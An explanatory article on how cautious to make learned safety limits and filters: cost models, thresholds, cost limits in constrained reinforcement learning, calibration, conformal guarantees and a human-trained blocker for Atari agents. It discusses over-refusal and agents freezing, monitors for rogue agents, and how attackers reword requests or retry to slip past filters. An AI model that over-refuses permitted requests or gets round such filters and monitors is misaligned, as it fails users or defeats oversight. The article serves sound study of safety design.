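# How cautious to make a learned safety limit, and what excess caution costs

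## Learned safety limits and the two ways they fail

A learned safety limit is a rule, learned from examples, for when an AI system should stop. People label situations, actions or texts as safe or unsafe, a model learns from those labels to score the danger of new cases, and the system stops whenever the score passes a set threshold. Engineers use such limits to keep robots away from people and fragile objects, and AI companies use them to decide which requests a chatbot should refuse. A limit can fail by letting something dangerous through or by stopping something harmless. A robot that stops too readily never finishes its task, and a chatbot that refuses too readily leaves ordinary questions unanswered.

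### Why designers learn the safety cost

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training by trial and error. A program, the agent, receives a number, the reward, after each action, and over many attempts it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Its way of choosing actions is its policy. For a self-driving car, the reward is easy to write down because it can be based on how soon the car arrives. Safety is harder to write down. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) gives the example of aggressive lane changes and risky overtakes. A formula that caught every unsafe manoeuvre would have to account for all the vehicles and pedestrians nearby and define what counts as aggressive, which people disagree about.

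The driving simulator in their experiments has a hand-written cost that penalizes leaving the road, driving backwards, speeding, and entering a fixed elliptical zone around another vehicle. On a real motorway, the size of that zone should change with conditions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of merging, where small gaps are safe enough in slow, dense traffic and good weather, but cars need larger ones at high speed in bad weather. A programmer could add terms for speed, weather, road surface and visibility, and would probably still leave something out. Yet a person who watches a lane change can usually tell whether it was reckless. Designers therefore collect such judgements and use them to train a **cost model**, a learned function that scores how unsafe a state, action, request or answer is.

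### What people label

The most detailed label applies to a single state, a snapshot of the situation at one step. Chirra and colleagues labelled single states in their driving tasks because an untrained agent drove so badly that any longer stretch would have contained something unsafe. For simpler tasks, they gave one label to each episode, a full run of 500 or 1,000 steps. Labelling every state takes a lot of work. Labelling longer stretches takes less, but it tends to make the learned cost too high because the evaluator marks a whole stretch as unsafe if it contains even one unsafe state. The evaluator in these experiments was a script with access to the true cost, so the labels had none of the inconsistency that human labels would have.

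A person can also compare two runs and say which was safer. Comparisons are easy to collect, but they only rank runs from safer to less safe and don't show where in that ranking runs become unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) therefore combines each comparison with a safe-or-unsafe label on both runs.

Chatbot developers do much the same with answers. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues had annotators mark an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, then rank pairs of answers to the same prompt by how harmful they were. The ranking can cause problems when both answers are safe, because training still pushes one answer's score above the other's. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives two examples of answers labeled "safe" that a cost model of this type scored at 0.80 and 0.70, both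 in the unsafe range.

Liu and colleagues survey a family of methods that need no explicit verdicts and instead infer the limits from what experts avoid. If a shortcut leads through some region and no expert ever takes it, the method treats the region as forbidden. Increasingly, other AI models do the labelling. In *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), three language models voted on whether each prompt, each piece of model reasoning and each final answer was safe, and people took over when the models in the majority could not support their verdict with a passage from the text.

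### The threshold and the cost limit

The **threshold** is the score above which the system treats a single item as unsafe and blocks it. Many chatbot filters produce a score between 0 and 1 and set the threshold at 0.5, mostly out of habit. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of filters in Southeast Asian languages, found that two filters trained for the job were highly sensitive to this choice and did best at about 0.1, on a measure that accounts for both kinds of error. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a filter that lets its operator adjust the threshold through a sensitivity setting.

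The **cost limit** is the maximum total or average safety cost that a policy may accumulate over an episode, or over all its outputs. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) tested simulated robots that had to cross cluttered rooms. Each step with an unsafe contact added 1 to the cost, and the limit was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. This limit allows 25 unsafe steps per episode on average, so it does not forbid any particular collision. Liu and colleagues point out that a policy can keep to an average limit and still enter a very dangerous state, if it does so rarely enough. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also criticises using one overall limit, because it cannot guarantee safety in any specific state.

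Research papers often use the word "threshold" for both the cutoff for counting a state as unsafe and the limit on an agent's cost, which is confusing because one system can have both. Chirra and colleagues set the threshold at one half, so a state counts as unsafe if the model's estimate of the chance that it is safe falls below that. In some of their tasks, they also set a cost limit of 40 per episode, on average. Tightening the threshold makes more states count as unsafe, while tightening the cost limit allows the agent fewer unsafe states without changing which states count as unsafe.

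### Constrained reinforcement learning

Training an agent to earn reward while it keeps its safety cost under a cost limit goes by the name of **constrained reinforcement learning**. Ray and colleagues write the problem like this:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right] \le d$$

Here π is the policy, and "max" means choosing the policy that makes the first expression as large as possible. The index t counts the steps of an episode, up to the last step, T. At step t, the reward is r_t and the safety cost is c_t. E with the subscript π is the expected value, the average over many episodes under that policy. People choose the cost limit, d. A hand-written c_t is exact by definition, but a learned one comes from the cost model, so the agent keeps to the limit only according to that model's estimates,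 and the true cost may be higher or lower.

Training algorithms commonly enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ that sets how much each unit of safety cost counts against reward. The agent maximises its reward minus λ times the amount by which its cost exceeds d. The algorithm raises λ while the average cost is above d and lowers it, though never below zero, when the cost falls below d. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) compares this to a collision fine for a self-driving car, where the designer picks an acceptable collision rate and training adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

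The alternative is to choose a fixed penalty in advance. Ray and colleagues argue against this because nobody can tell beforehand how safe a given penalty will make the agent. A penalty that is too small produces an unsafe agent, and one that is too severe may prevent the agent from learning anything.

### Misses and false alarms

Whenever a system compares one item with a threshold, there are four possible outcomes.

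| | The system blocks it | The system allows it |
|---|---|---|
| **The item is unsafe** | Correct block | Miss (false negative) |
| **The item is safe** | False alarm (false positive) | Correct pass |

Suppose a wheeled robot has to cross a room full of vases. If the cost model gives a low score to a path that runs through a vase, the robot takes it and breaks the vase. This is a **miss**. If the model gives a high score to a path with plenty of room on both sides, the robot does not take it, which is a **false alarm**. A chatbot's filter makes the first error when it passes a request for help smuggling a weapon through airport security as harmless, and the second when it blocks a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

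Researchers usually report the two errors as rates with different denominators. Wu and colleagues define the false negative rate as the share of unsafe items that a filter passes, and the false positive rate as the share of safe items that it blocks. A false positive rate of 5% can therefore mean few blocked requests or many, depending on how many safe requests come in.

### Why the two errors trade off

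Suppose a filter gives harmless requests scores between 0 and 0.6, and harmful ones scores between 0.4 and 1. A request that scores between 0.4 and 0.6 could be either. If the filter blocks only requests that score above 0.6, it lets through every harmful request in that range. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 blocks every harmful request, but also every harmless one in that range. A threshold in between produces some of both errors, and moving it reduces one only by increasing the other.

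Real filters show the same exchange, usually on worse terms. *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (2025) reports on a keyword filter with three levels of strictness, tried on 60 prompts:

| Setting | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 57% | 3% |
| Middle | 40% | 7% |
| Strict | 27% | 43% |

The first tightening adds few false alarms for the misses it removes. The second removes another 13 percentage points of misses but adds about 37 points of false alarms, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error is expected to do. Sixty prompts are few, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but a similar tradeoff appears elsewhere. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) adjusted the thresholds of filters that screen instructions to robots. For most of the filters to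 miss fewer than half of the instructions that only implied harm, they had to accept false alarms on about 10% of harmless instructions.

A better cost model can reduce both kinds of error at once, because it narrows the range of scores that safe and unsafe items share. In *StepShield* (2026), a test of monitors for AI agents that go rogue, a language model acting as judge caught 95.4% of the bad cases and raised false alarms on 5.6% of the harmless ones, while a simple pattern matcher caught 86% and raised false alarms on 78%. The choice of threshold doesn't explain this gap, because the judge made fewer errors of both kinds.

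### What too much caution looks like

In agents that move, the extreme form of excess caution is **freezing**, where the agent fails to act or to reach its goal because every useful course of action scores as too risky. Li and colleagues ran comparisons that show both ways of failing. A simulated robot had to press the right buttons in a cluttered space. The cost limit was always 40, and only the source of the safety cost changed.

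| Safety cost used in training | Reward earned | True safety cost (limit 40) |
|---|---|---|
| The true cost | 8.96 | 38.25 |
| Learned from labels on segments | −2.01 | 4.26 |
| Learned by the standard comparison method | 9.01 | 50.78 |
| Learned by their corrected comparison method | 8.73 | 37.51 |

The limit was the same, and reasonable, in every row. In the second row, the agent used about a tenth of the cost it was allowed and achieved nothing, which Li and colleagues attribute to a cost model that overestimates danger. In the third row, the cost model underestimated danger, mainly because it gave too little weight to rare runs in which one collision leads to many more. As a result, the agent satisfied the learned limit but broke the true one.

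An exact cost does not give full protection either. Ray and colleagues had a four-legged robot that learned to move around well without a cost limit. Under the limit of 25, with an exact cost, the two training methods that used a multiplier left it with roughly 0% and 5% of the reward that a standard method earned without the limit. These figures alone are not enough to tell whether the robot stood still or thrashed about without getting anywhere, but either way the task did not get done.

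In language models, the corresponding fault is **over-refusal**, when a model or its filter refuses a harmless request. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a common cause, a filter that reacts to harmful-sounding words regardless of context. Such a filter could refuse the question about killing a frozen program. Measuring only harm does not reveal over-refusal, because a chatbot that refuses everything gives no harmful answers. Dai and colleagues note that a refusal can count as safe without helping the person who asked, so they train a separate model to score helpfulness.

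False alarms may also be harder to correct than misses when an agent's own behaviour supplies the training data. Chirra and colleagues found that agents became too cautious when training kept only a small store of past labels. They suggest that this happens because the agent avoids safe states that the cost model scores too high, so no new labels arrive to correct those scores. If the model instead scores a dangerous state too low, the agent goes there, the evaluator labels the state as unsafe, and the next round of training corrects the score.

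## Rules for choosing a threshold when the two errors cost different amounts

A threshold of 0.5 makes sense only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and usually they are not. A bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because fraud could cost it the whole sum while a wrong refusal only annoys a customer. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) uses this example to introduce the standard rule of choosing the action with the lower expected cost.

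### The expected-cost rule

Let p be the probability that an item is unsafe, C_miss the cost of a miss and C_false the cost of a false alarm. Allowing the item costs p × C_miss on average, because the harm occurs only if the item is unsafe. Blocking it costs (1 − p) × C_false. The system should block when allowing would cost more:

$$p\,C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$$

Collecting the terms in p gives the threshold, t:

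$$p > t = \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

The idea of weighting each decision by its consequences goes back at least to Chow (1957). *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* describes a system for reading printed characters, designed to minimise expected risk using these weights.

The threshold depends only on the **cost ratio**, which is the number of false alarms that people judge to be as bad as one miss. If the ratio is 99 to 1, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 0.01. The system then blocks an item with a 2% chance of being unsafe, although that item is almost certainly harmless. A system's **safety margin** is the range of probably harmless items it is set to block, which here means items with a 1% to 50% chance of being unsafe.

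The formula also works backwards. If the score is a true probability, a threshold of t implies that a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. A threshold of 0.5 implies that the two are equally bad, and the threshold of 0.1 that suited two filters for Southeast Asian languages implies that a miss is nine times as bad. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.42 for a safety filter in road traffic. If that score is read as a probability, a miss is only about 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm, which seems low for traffic.

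The losses from each error can also differ from item to item. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a tutorial for the software library scikit-learn, uses card payments as an example. Allowing a legitimate payment earns the bank 2% of the amount, and allowing a fraudulent one loses the full amount. Refusing a legitimate payment loses €5, and refusing a fraudulent one gains €50. The bank should therefore refuse a €10 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 8%, but a €1,000 payment once it passes about 2.3%. A chatbot's filter could likewise use a lower threshold for refusing questions about pathogens than for refusing questions about insults.

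Each cost in the formula is a difference between two outcomes. A missed fraud costs the bank the amount of the payment plus the €50 it would have gained by refusing. Elkan warns that people often measure the two errors from different baselines. A widely used German loan dataset assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, even though the bank has the same cash after either refusal.

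Some systems can also abstain and ask a person to decide. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the rule for this case too, which is to abstain when the best automatic decision has a higher expected cost than abstaining. Suppose allowing a harmful item costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, and a human review costs half as much as a false alarm. The system then allows items with less than about a 0.5% probability of being harmful, blocks those above 50%, and sends the rest to a reviewer.

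### A million requests

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 100 are unsafe. Its filter catches 95% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore catches 95 unsafe requests and misses 5, but it also flags 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

Whether the filter is worth having depends on the cost ratio. The table counts each false alarm as one unit of harm.

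| Cost ratio | No filter | This filter | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 10,000 | 10,499 | 999,900 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 100,000 | 14,999 | 999,900 |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 100,000,000 | 5,009,999 | 999,900 |

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the filter does slightly more harm than having no filter. It breaks even near 105 to 1, where the 95 misses it prevents weigh as much as its 9,999 false alarms, and at 1,000 to 1 it clearly does more good than harm. Above about 198,000 to 1, refusing every request would be better because it would prevent the five remaining misses. At 100 to 1, the threshold is too low, but the filter could still be useful with a higher one, which would drop the flags that are least likely to be correct.

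Real filters can do much worse than this one. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta, flagged 85% of a curated set of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless cases. On the same million requests, it would break even only if a missed violation were about 1,060 times as bad as a false alarm. On prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material an AI agent will read, it caught 54% with 10% false alarms, which would raise the break-even ratio to about 1,850 to 1.

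### Correcting for the base rate

The **base rate** is the share of items that are unsafe where the system is used. In the example it is 1 in 10,000. Test sets for filters contain a much larger share of unsafe items. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) used four sets of moderation and safety data in which between 44% and 67% of the items were unsafe. A model that learns from such a mixture will overstate the danger in ordinary traffic.

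Elkan gives a formula for correcting the score. It is simplest in terms of odds, p/(1 − p). If b is the base rate in the training data and b′ the base rate in use, the corrected probability p′ satisfies:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

If a model trained on half-unsafe data gives a request a score of 0.99, the request's odds of being unsafe are 99 to 1 at the training base rate. The base odds were 1 to 1 in training but are 1 to 9,999 in use, so the corrected odds are 99 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.98%. That is slightly below the 1% threshold implied by a cost ratio of 99 to 1, so the filter should let the request through.

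The correction assumes that the proportions of safe and unsafe items have changed but the kinds of items in each group have not. This assumption fails if the training set is full of harmless requests chosen because they look dangerous, since ordinary users send few of those.

Elkan argues that changing the mix of training data, which some designers do to make a model more cautious, has little effect on two standard types of classifier. He recommends training on the data as they are, estimating the probability, and then applying the cost rule as a separate step.

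### When scores are not probabilities

Scores are **calibrated** if they match real frequencies, so that one in five items scored 0.2 is unsafe. The expected-cost rule depends on calibration, and many filters' scores are badly calibrated.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine filters built on language models. They grouped each filter's verdicts by stated confidence and measured the average gap between that confidence and how often the verdicts were right. The best filter for user requests, WildGuard, had an average gap of 14.4 percentage points. Several filters gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence, including many that were wrong. On jailbreaks, prompts written to get around safety training, WildGuard still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones well, but its gap grew to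 34.9 points. A threshold of 0.01 means little when confidence is off by this much. Some filters don't readily provide a score to set a threshold on. *TWGuard* (2026) notes that filters built on language models give a verdict at a fixed threshold, and its developers had to recover a score from the probability of the first token, or piece of text, in the answer.

Messoudi and Mansar measured what happens when people assume that scores are calibrated. Their test models made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to allow a message, and the share of bad items among those allowed had to stay within a budget. Setting the threshold equal to the budget would be safe if the scores were calibrated, but the share of bad items exceeded the budget in 42% of 250 settings, once by 73 percentage points.

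The same shortcut can also block far too much. On one data set, with a budget of 15%, a model called Jev accepted only 68.7% of harmless requests. A threshold chosen with held-out data (labelled examples set aside for this purpose) raised that to 96.8% and still kept the unsafe share at 12.8%. Jev's scores were quite well calibrated here. The shortcut was too strict because a threshold of 0.15 limits the risk of each allowed request, while the budget applied to the average over all allowed requests, most of which were far safer.

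Good calibration doesn't make a filter useful either. A model that gave every request in the million a score of 0.0001 would be perfectly calibrated and would catch nothing. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) reports the opposite extreme. In seven setups that used prompted language models to sort support tickets, the scores were so weak that a fixed break-even rule deferred every ticket, so it made no decisions, right or wrong.

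The usual remedy is to search for the best threshold on labelled data instead of calculating it. In scikit-learn's other example, about bank loans, a miss costs five times as much as a false alarm. The tutorial gives the theoretical threshold as 1/5, though Elkan's formula gives 1/6, or about 0.17. The search gave 0.03, which reduced the total cost on new data from 209 units at the default threshold of 0.5 to 143. When the search reused the model's training data, it gave 0.25, because a model's scores look more reliable on examples it was trained on. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* similarly finds that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

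### Costs that people cannot price or agree on

Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, object that putting numbers on the two errors is sometimes "difficult or immoral". It is hard to say how many refused chemistry questions are as bad as one poisoning, but any threshold set for a filter implies an answer, even if nobody discussed it.

Attempts to avoid choosing a cost ratio tend to hide the choice. One workaround that Feng, Zhou and Tong mention sets the ratio from the sizes of the two classes, so that errors on the rarer class count for more. If 100 requests in a million are unsafe, the ratio is 9,999 to 1, whether those requests are about nerve gas or swearing. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) computes an "optimal" threshold for filters by maximising the share of harmful items caught plus the share of harmless items passed, which amounts to using the same ratio.

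The objection is stronger for catastrophes. If one miss could kill millions of people, someone might defend treating it as a billion times worse than a false alarm. The threshold would then be about one in a billion, and no collection of labelled examples could show whether a score that low was accurate. If a miss is treated as infinitely bad, the threshold is zero and the system blocks everything.

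The same difficulty arises when a regulator decides whether to release a whole model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The regulator needs at least 915 tests without a failure to rule out a harm with a rate of 1%, and at least 92,097 for a rate of 0.01%. Even with this modest ratio, the second figure is beyond existing practice.

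Disagreement about the ratio often matters less than it seems. In the million-request example, anyone whose ratio is between about 106 and 197,000 to 1 should prefer the filter both to no filter and to refusing everything. Drummond and Holte (2005) discuss judging classifiers by their expected cost over a range of possible costs. This shows where such agreement ends. If some people's ratios are below 105, better measurements of the filter will not settle the argument, because the dispute is about values.

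### Capping one of the errors

With **Neyman-Pearson classification**, people cap the rate of the more serious error, and the method then makes the other error as rare as it can within that cap. A company might decide to let through at most 5% of unsafe requests, then choose the threshold that meets this limit with the fewest false alarms. The company doesn't have to put a number on how bad each error is, which is harder to state and check than a tolerable miss rate. The miss rate also doesn't depend on the base rate, because it is calculated only from unsafe requests.

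A textbook example shows the downside the cap can have. Each item's reading follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for unsafe items and 2 for safe ones, so the filter allows items with readings above a cutoff. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives the first two cutoffs below, and the rest follows from the curves.

| Cutoff | Misses | False alarms |
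|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (fewest errors in total, if half the items are unsafe) | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 1.65 (misses capped at 5%) | 5% | 36% |
| 2.33 (misses capped at 1%) | 1% | 63% |

Lowering the cap from 5% to 1% would stop four more of the 100 unsafe requests in the earlier example but add more than 260,000 refusals, or over 65,000 false alarms for each miss avoided. Some harms may justify this, but someone who considers only the miss rate might never notice the added false alarms.

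A cutoff that meets the cap in a sample may still exceed it in the whole population. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 items each and chose the cutoff that kept misses at 5% in each sample. Only about half of the resulting filters kept to 5% in the whole population, because a sample is as likely to understate a filter's miss rate as to overstate it. Their method sets aside some examples of the serious class, ranks them by score, and picks a cutoff strict enough that the true miss rate has only a small chance, such as 5%, of exceeding the cap.

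For a 5% cap, this takes at least 59 unsafe examples. With exactly 59, the filter must block everything that scores at or above the lowest-scoring one. *Beyond Red-Teaming* computes a similar "pessimistic" threshold, set at the lowest score of any known harmful example so that it misses none of them. With thousands of examples, though, a single harmless text mislabelled as harmful could lower the threshold for all users.

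The opposite approach is to cap false alarms and then minimise misses. Chow's 1957 paper offered a version of this, minimising errors for a given rejection rate. The road-traffic filter with the 0.42 threshold had a cap of 3% false alarms, and in testing it wrongly flagged 2.7% of safe items and missed 2.0% of unsafe ones. A cap suits a company whose customers leave after too many refusals, or whose reviewers can check only so many flags a day. *TWGuard* reports that false alarms in the field hurt users' experience and raised maintenance costs. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which screen requests to its chatbots, also have a limit on refusals.

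A cap on false alarms does not limit the number of misses. If attackers sent 10,000 unsafe requests in the million instead of 100, a filter that missed 5% of them would let through 500 instead of 5 under the same cap.

For a given filter and stream of requests, a cap on misses or on false alarms sets a threshold, and that threshold implies some cost ratio. The caps and the expected-cost rule respond differently when the filter or the requests change. If engineers improve the filter, a cap on misses turns the whole improvement into fewer false alarms, a cap on false alarms turns it into fewer misses, and the expected-cost rule divides it according to the cost of each error.

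### Guarantees from held-out data

**Conformal risk control** is a way to guarantee an average error rate without trusting the model's scores. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with a finished model and a set of labelled examples that it has not seen. People choose what counts as a loss and how much average loss, α, they will accept. If each item's loss is either 0 or 1, the method picks the least cautious threshold that satisfies

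$$\frac{(\text{losses on the } n \text{ held-out items}) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

Adding the extra 1 means assuming that the next, unseen item will go wrong. The expected loss on that item is then at most α, however poor the scores are. Poor scores only make the filter less useful, because it has to block more to meet the target.

The method need not be much stricter than its target. In one test, a model marked growths in images of the gut, and the loss was the share of the growth that it missed. With 1,000 held-out images and a target of 10%, the average loss over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%.

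*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies this to an AI agent that operates a phone. A second model scores each tap or typed entry before it happens, and the loss is 1 if a harmful action goes ahead. With a target of 1% and 999 held-out actions, the threshold may let through at most nine harmful ones. With fewer than 99 held-out actions, no threshold meets the target, even if it lets through nothing harmful.

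*CORA* describes this as a guarantee that no more than 1% of the agent's autonomous actions are harmful. The formula gives a weaker guarantee, because it divides by all the actions the agent proposes, not just those it carries out. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 actions, the system lets 200 through, and 10 of these are harmful. That meets the 1% target, but 5% of the actions carried out were harmful. And if only 1 proposed action in 10,000 is harmful, the agent can meet the target with no safeguard.

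The guarantee also holds only on average, so a low error rate on common items can hide a high one on rare items. To address this, *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) gives each type of field in an AI agent's tool calls its own threshold and risk budget, provided there are enough examples of that type.

The guarantee also assumes that more caution never increases the loss. This is true of a filter that blocks single items, but a car that brakes whenever it is unsure may cause a crash. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) faces this problem when it adjusts an agent's whole policy instead of a threshold on items. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this assumption the loss can exceed the target by almost any amount, up to the maximum possible. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) recovers an approximate guarantee if the held-out set is large compared with the number of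 settings to choose from.

Messoudi and Mansar use a related method, Learn Then Test, which limits the chance of choosing a threshold whose unsafe share exceeds the budget. It tests thresholds in a fixed order and keeps those for which the held-out data give strong evidence that the unsafe share is within budget. The unsafe share exceeded the budget in 7.8% of the settings where the method returned a usable threshold, compared with 51.7% when they picked the threshold that looked best on the same data.

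But the method often found no acceptable threshold and fell back on blocking everything. With a 5% budget, it certified a threshold for only 10 of 47 combinations of model and data set. Even a filter that makes no errors needs at least 45 allowed examples to pass at that budget, and about 23,000 at a budget of 0.01%.

### Attackers

All these methods assume that future items will resemble past ones, and attackers have reasons to break that assumption. The simplest way is to send more harmful requests. If a campaign raises the number from 100 to 10,000 in a million, the filter from the earlier example catches 9,500 of them and raises 9,900 false alarms. The filter is then worth using as long as missing a harmful request is at least slightly worse than a false alarm. The expected-cost rule still works if someone measures the new base rate and corrects the scores, which would flag more requests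 during the attack and fewer afterwards. But a company that corrects slowly will be too lenient when the attack starts and too strict once it has ended.

Attackers who change what they send are harder to deal with. If they reword harmful requests until these score like harmless ones, Elkan's correction no longer applies, because the unsafe items are of a new kind. For the same reason, a tested miss rate and a conformal guarantee are no longer reliable. *CORA* allows for some change by giving more weight to held-out examples that resemble current use, such as those from apps that people now open more often. But this requires knowing how use has shifted, and attackers' next wording is hard to know in advance.

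The rule also treats each request as a separate event. If a filter has a 5% miss rate and attempts are independent, someone who tries again after each refusal has a 64% chance of getting past it within 20 attempts. A lower threshold would help a little, but it would also refuse more requests from everyone else. Limiting repeated attempts from one account targets the attacker more directly.

### How caution adds up

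Designers can add caution in the labels, the cost model, the threshold and the cost limit. Each addition may be reasonable on its own, but problems arise when several people allow for the same danger without knowing that the others have done so.

Labels come first. Suppose three raters judge each item independently, and each wrongly flags 10% of safe items and misses 20% of unsafe ones.

| Rule for combining the raters | False alarms | Misses |
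|---|---|---|
| Unsafe if any rater flags it | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Unsafe if a majority flag it | 2.8% | 10.4% |
| Unsafe only if all three flag it | 0.1% | 48.8% |

Real raters tend to make mistakes on the same items, so combining their ratings changes less than the table suggests. Still, the choice between the first two rules, which can seem minor, changes the number of false alarms almost tenfold.

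Labels that mark some safe items as unsafe can make a cap on misses too strict. In *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021) use the same two bell curves and suppose that 15% of the items labelled unsafe are really safe, and 15% of those labelled safe are really unsafe. Capping misses at 5% according to these labels moves the cutoff from 1.65 to 2.52, because the filter has to block harmless items mislabelled as unsafe to meet the cap. True misses fall to about 0.6%, far below the intended 5%, and false alarms rise from 36% to about 70%.

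The "any rater" rule produces errors on this scale. In data that are half unsafe, about 21% of the items it marks as unsafe would be harmless. Yao and colleagues offer a correction for wrong labels, but it requires a cautious estimate of how common they are. If the estimate is too high, the true miss rate can exceed the cap.

Training the cost model can add a second margin. Unsafe examples are often rare, so developers give them extra weight, which raises the model's scores. *StateComp* (2026), a paper on when AI agents should compress their records of past events, derives how the threshold must move to compensate. If training counts each unsafe example 99 times, a true probability of 0.01 becomes a score of 0.5. At a cost ratio of 99 to 1, the right threshold moves from 0.01 to 0.5. A designer who leaves it at 0.01 counts the ratio twice. The system then blocks anything with a true probability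 above about 1 in 9,800, as if a miss were 9,801 times as bad as a false alarm. *CORA* also gives harmful examples extra weight but avoids this mistake by setting the threshold afterwards from held-out data. Some methods add a further margin by acting on the upper end of the plausible range for the true cost instead of on the model's best estimate.

A rule can add extra caution to the threshold itself. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), a paper on computer security alerts, derives its threshold from the expected-cost formula and then also escalates uncertain alerts that score slightly below it. The formula already sets a low threshold because misses do more harm than false alarms, so the second rule counts the same risk again. This would be justified if uncertain alerts were known to score too low, but correcting the scores would then be cleaner.

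Constrained reinforcement learning also limits the total cost of an episode. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, all of them safe, and the cost model has learned to predict the average label. Under the "any rater" rule, each safe step adds 0.271, for a total of 271. Under majority voting, the total is still 28. The limit in the experiments by Ray and colleagues was 25 per episode, so this agent would exceed it under either rule. It can lower its cost only by seeking out states that raters seldom flag by mistake, and those may be states in which it does nothing.

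Elkan's advice to estimate first and decide afterwards also helps here. If raters try to label accurately and cost models are trained for accuracy, the safety margin is all in the threshold, where people can see its size and work out the cost ratio it implies.

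## A human-trained blocker in Atari games: raising the threshold until the agent can learn

An agent that learns by trial and error normally has to cause an accident before it can learn to avoid one. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to prevent this in Atari games by having a person block accidents at first, while a neural network learned to take over. Their work is an early example of choosing a threshold mainly to avoid missing accidents.

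### From human overseer to blocker

Two of the researchers took turns as overseer, with the game slowed down so that they had time to react. Whenever the agent proposed an action that was about to cause a catastrophe, the overseer sent a safe action to the game instead and gave the agent a penalty. A catastrophe was anything the overseer would not accept even once, including at the start of training. The system stored each frame of the game, the action the agent proposed, and whether the overseer blocked it.

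After about four and a half hours, the researchers paused the game and trained a neural network, the blocker, to predict the person's decisions. It is a cost model that scores each proposed action between 0 and 1. The blocker then replaced the person, and the agent trained under it at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

The blocker stayed on for the rest of training because agents forget. For comparison, the researchers trained agents that received the penalty but were not blocked. Their catastrophe rate fell over time but never reached zero. Once an agent learns to avoid a catastrophe, it sees no new examples of it, and further learning gradually overwrites what it learned. In one agent that had already mastered Pong, the probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and three in ten.

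### The threshold rule

Saunders and colleagues trained the network to match the labels and chose the threshold afterwards. Under their rule, the designer starts with a very low threshold, at which the blocker stops anything that looks remotely like a catastrophe and raises many false alarms. The designer then raises it gradually until the agent can learn the game.

This rule caps misses at zero, so the blocker has to catch every catastrophe in the labelled data. False alarms matter only if they prevent learning. The textbook method would raise the threshold as far as the cap allows. This rule stops earlier, at the first threshold that lets the agent learn, and any gap between the two thresholds is a safety margin. If the agent can learn only at thresholds that miss some catastrophes, the designer still has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one catastrophe.

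The labelled catastrophes are the only evidence that the threshold is too high, so the rule assumes that the data contain plenty of them. In a shorter version of *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) confirm that they used the catastrophes they had gathered to choose the threshold. They had 120 for Pong. Even if the blocker caught all 120 without having trained on any of them, we could be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 2.5% of similar catastrophes. To show a miss rate below 0.1% with the same confidence, it would have to catch about 3,000 without a miss.

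How long it takes to collect them depends on how often the agent tries something catastrophic. The 2017 paper gives a formula for the time a person must spend:

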